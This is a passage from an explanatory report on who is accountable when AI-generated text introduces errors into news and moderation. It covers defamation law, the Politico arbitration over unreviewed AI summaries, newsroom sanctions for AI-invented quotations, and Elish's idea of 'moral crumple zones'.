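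American law gives more weight to the publisher's state of mind. A politician who sues a newspaper for defamation must show that it knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. An editor who never read an AI-written article had no doubts about it, so skipping review could make the newspaper harder to sue. A court might still find recklessness if the newspaper deliberately avoided checking the article despite knowing that its software regularly invented facts. Private individuals usually need to prove only negligence, and a newspaper's failure to follow its own rule on checking AI text would be useful evidence.

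Prompt corrections can reduce what a publisher owes. In California, a newspaper that properly corrects a story after the person concerned demands it generally has to pay only for financial losses that person can prove. This gives publishers a reason to correct mistakes openly, since silently changing the text wouldn't qualify.

Press councils can criticise a publication but mostly can't make it pay. In 2023 the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* presented answers from a chatbot as an interview with Michael Schumacher, the former racing driver, whose family has kept his health private since a skiing accident. The German Press Council reprimanded the magazine. The publisher apologised, dismissed the editor-in-chief and later paid the family €200,000. The magazine knew the interview was artificial when it printed it, so this wasn't a failure to notice an AI error.

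A publisher that leaves out a label required by Article 50 of the AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. According to the European Commission, national market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. A publisher that includes the label avoids this fine but can still be sued for defamation.

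### How newsrooms punished the people involved

Publishers have responded very differently to writers who used AI against the rules or without telling readers. Four cases from 2026 show the range:

| Publication | What the writer did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | Staff reporter published an AI paraphrase as quotations | Dismissed, article withdrawn |
| Mediahuis | Senior fellow published false quotations from AI tools | Temporarily suspended, republished pieces withdrawn |
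| Financial Times | Guest columnist used AI to shorten his draft | Disclaimer above the column |
| Wall Street Journal | Guest columnist wrote with AI | No sanction, newspaper defended him |

The two harsher outcomes followed false quotations, which harm the people misquoted as well as readers. Ars Technica and Mediahuis also had more power over their writers. An employer can dismiss a reporter, but a newspaper can do little to a Harvard professor beyond withdrawing his column or refusing the next one.

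The Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal disagreed about similar conduct because they had different rules. The Financial Times bans AI in the writing process, but the Journal had published no AI rules for contributors. Other publications have been stricter. The Sydney Morning Herald removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI to write it, and the Australian site Crikey took down a series because the writer had edited it with ChatGPT, according to Tobitt.

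Outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone above the writer faced consequences. Dupré reports that Ars Technica's editor-in-chief apologised, and that the site later said it had taken "the appropriate internal steps" but would not discuss personnel decisions. The reporter lost his job, but readers don't know whether the site changed how editors check quotations.

### The Politico arbitration

Journalists at the American news organisation Politico forced the company itself to answer for missing human review. In 2024, their union, the PEN Guild, had negotiated a contract that required Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would substantially change journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. The contract also required any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and include human oversight.

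The dispute concerned two products, Live Summaries and Capitol AI Report-Builder. Live Summaries produced running coverage of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. Report-Builder let subscribers to Politico's professional service generate 500-word policy reports that cited Politico journalists' work. According to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations*, the union complained that one live summary used "criminal migrants", a phrase Politico's style guide bars.

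On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract over both products by failing to give proper notice or provide human oversight. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the summaries had appeared prominently on the homepage without human editing, and Politico had not corrected their factual errors. The reports contained "glaring errors" and also had no editorial review. The arbitrator wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". These findings come from a summary by the union, which won the case, and Ponsford (2025) also attributes them to the union in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*.

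The ruling left the remedy to negotiation, which took months. Politico eventually agreed to close Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The union could have accepted an editor's review of each summary instead.

The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, 15 months before the ruling. The vice-presidential debate took place that October, so Politico seems to have used Live Summaries again after the union first complained.

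Even so, the union had a power that staff with only a house policy lack. Management writes a house policy, can change it at any time and decides whether anyone has broken it. It can discipline a reporter who ignores the policy, but the reporter usually cannot make the company follow it. A union contract binds both sides, so if the company breaks it, the union can file a grievance and take it to an outside arbitrator, whose decision American courts will normally enforce.

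Contracts have limits too. They protect only newsrooms that have a union with enough bargaining power. Readers benefit from the oversight clause but can't enforce it, and the union could trade it for higher pay in the next negotiation.

### Does the nearest person take the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, who wrote about "liability sponges" with Tim Hwang, developed the idea further in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in automated systems the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

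One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Much of the early blame fell on them, although other people had designed the control room. Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to handle a situation they had little practice with because of automation.

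Outsourced moderators rarely take the blame in public, although they might seem likely scapegoats because they don't control the rules, the software or the size of the queue. Regulators pursue the company, and users don't know who reviewed their posts. When two of Meta's reviewers made the same mistake about a news post, the Oversight Board concluded that the rule was unclear, not that the reviewers were careless.

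Elish's argument fits much better inside the contracting firms. In 2019 Casey Newton reported in The Verge that moderators at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix could lose their jobs over a handful of errors a week. An accuracy target can also become unfair when the software changes. A hypothetical moderator gets 99 percent of easy posts right and 90 percent of hard ones. If 60 percent of her queue is easy, her overall accuracy is 95.4 percent, just above a target of 95. If the platform lets software decide all the easy posts, her accuracy falls to 90 percent. She is as good as before but now misses the target because of a decision she had no part in.

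Elish's pattern fits some reporters better than others. Benj Edwards at Ars Technica was ill, but he fits it poorly because he chose the AI tools himself and could have checked the quotations. Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive, fits it even less well. The Sacramento Bee's reporters are closer to the pattern because their company supplied the rewriting tool and vouched for its accuracy.

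The Cleveland.com reporter had no control over the story that wrongly carried her byline, yet readers would have blamed her for any mistake in it. Replacing her name with a desk's name was fairer to her, but readers now have no named person to ask about the story.

### The case for personal responsibility

Journalists have good reasons to accept personal responsibility. A reporter is often the only person who was at the interview or has the recording, so she can check a quotation faster than anyone else. If she knew the publisher would take all the blame, she would have less reason to check it. Responsibility also supports her independence, because a publisher that had to answer alone for every sentence would want to control how she works, down to which sources she calls.

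Using AI also does not excuse failings that have nothing to do with it. The Irish Times points out that the basic principles in Mediahuis's AI guidelines, such as quoting people accurately, are not new. It argues that Vandermeersch should have warned the Irish editors as soon as he learned that some quotations were false. He waited for months, though no tool or workload forced him to. Concealing a known error is a better reason to punish a journalist than failing to notice one.

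The argument is much weaker when the reporter lacks the power, information or time to review properly. Crootof and colleagues include all three among their conditions for blaming a reviewer fairly. An editor who has only a minute to check each AI summary could refuse, or at least warn her manager, but a junior employee may reasonably fear losing her job if she does, so the manager who set that pace should answer for the errors first.

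Blaming one person for a mistake doesn't have to excuse others. Ars Technica could hold Edwards responsible for the quotations and still ask why no editor had opened the blog they supposedly came from. Before a newsroom decides whether to discipline a reviewer, it should find out who chose the tool, what it told staff about the tool's errors, and how much else the reviewer had to check that day.
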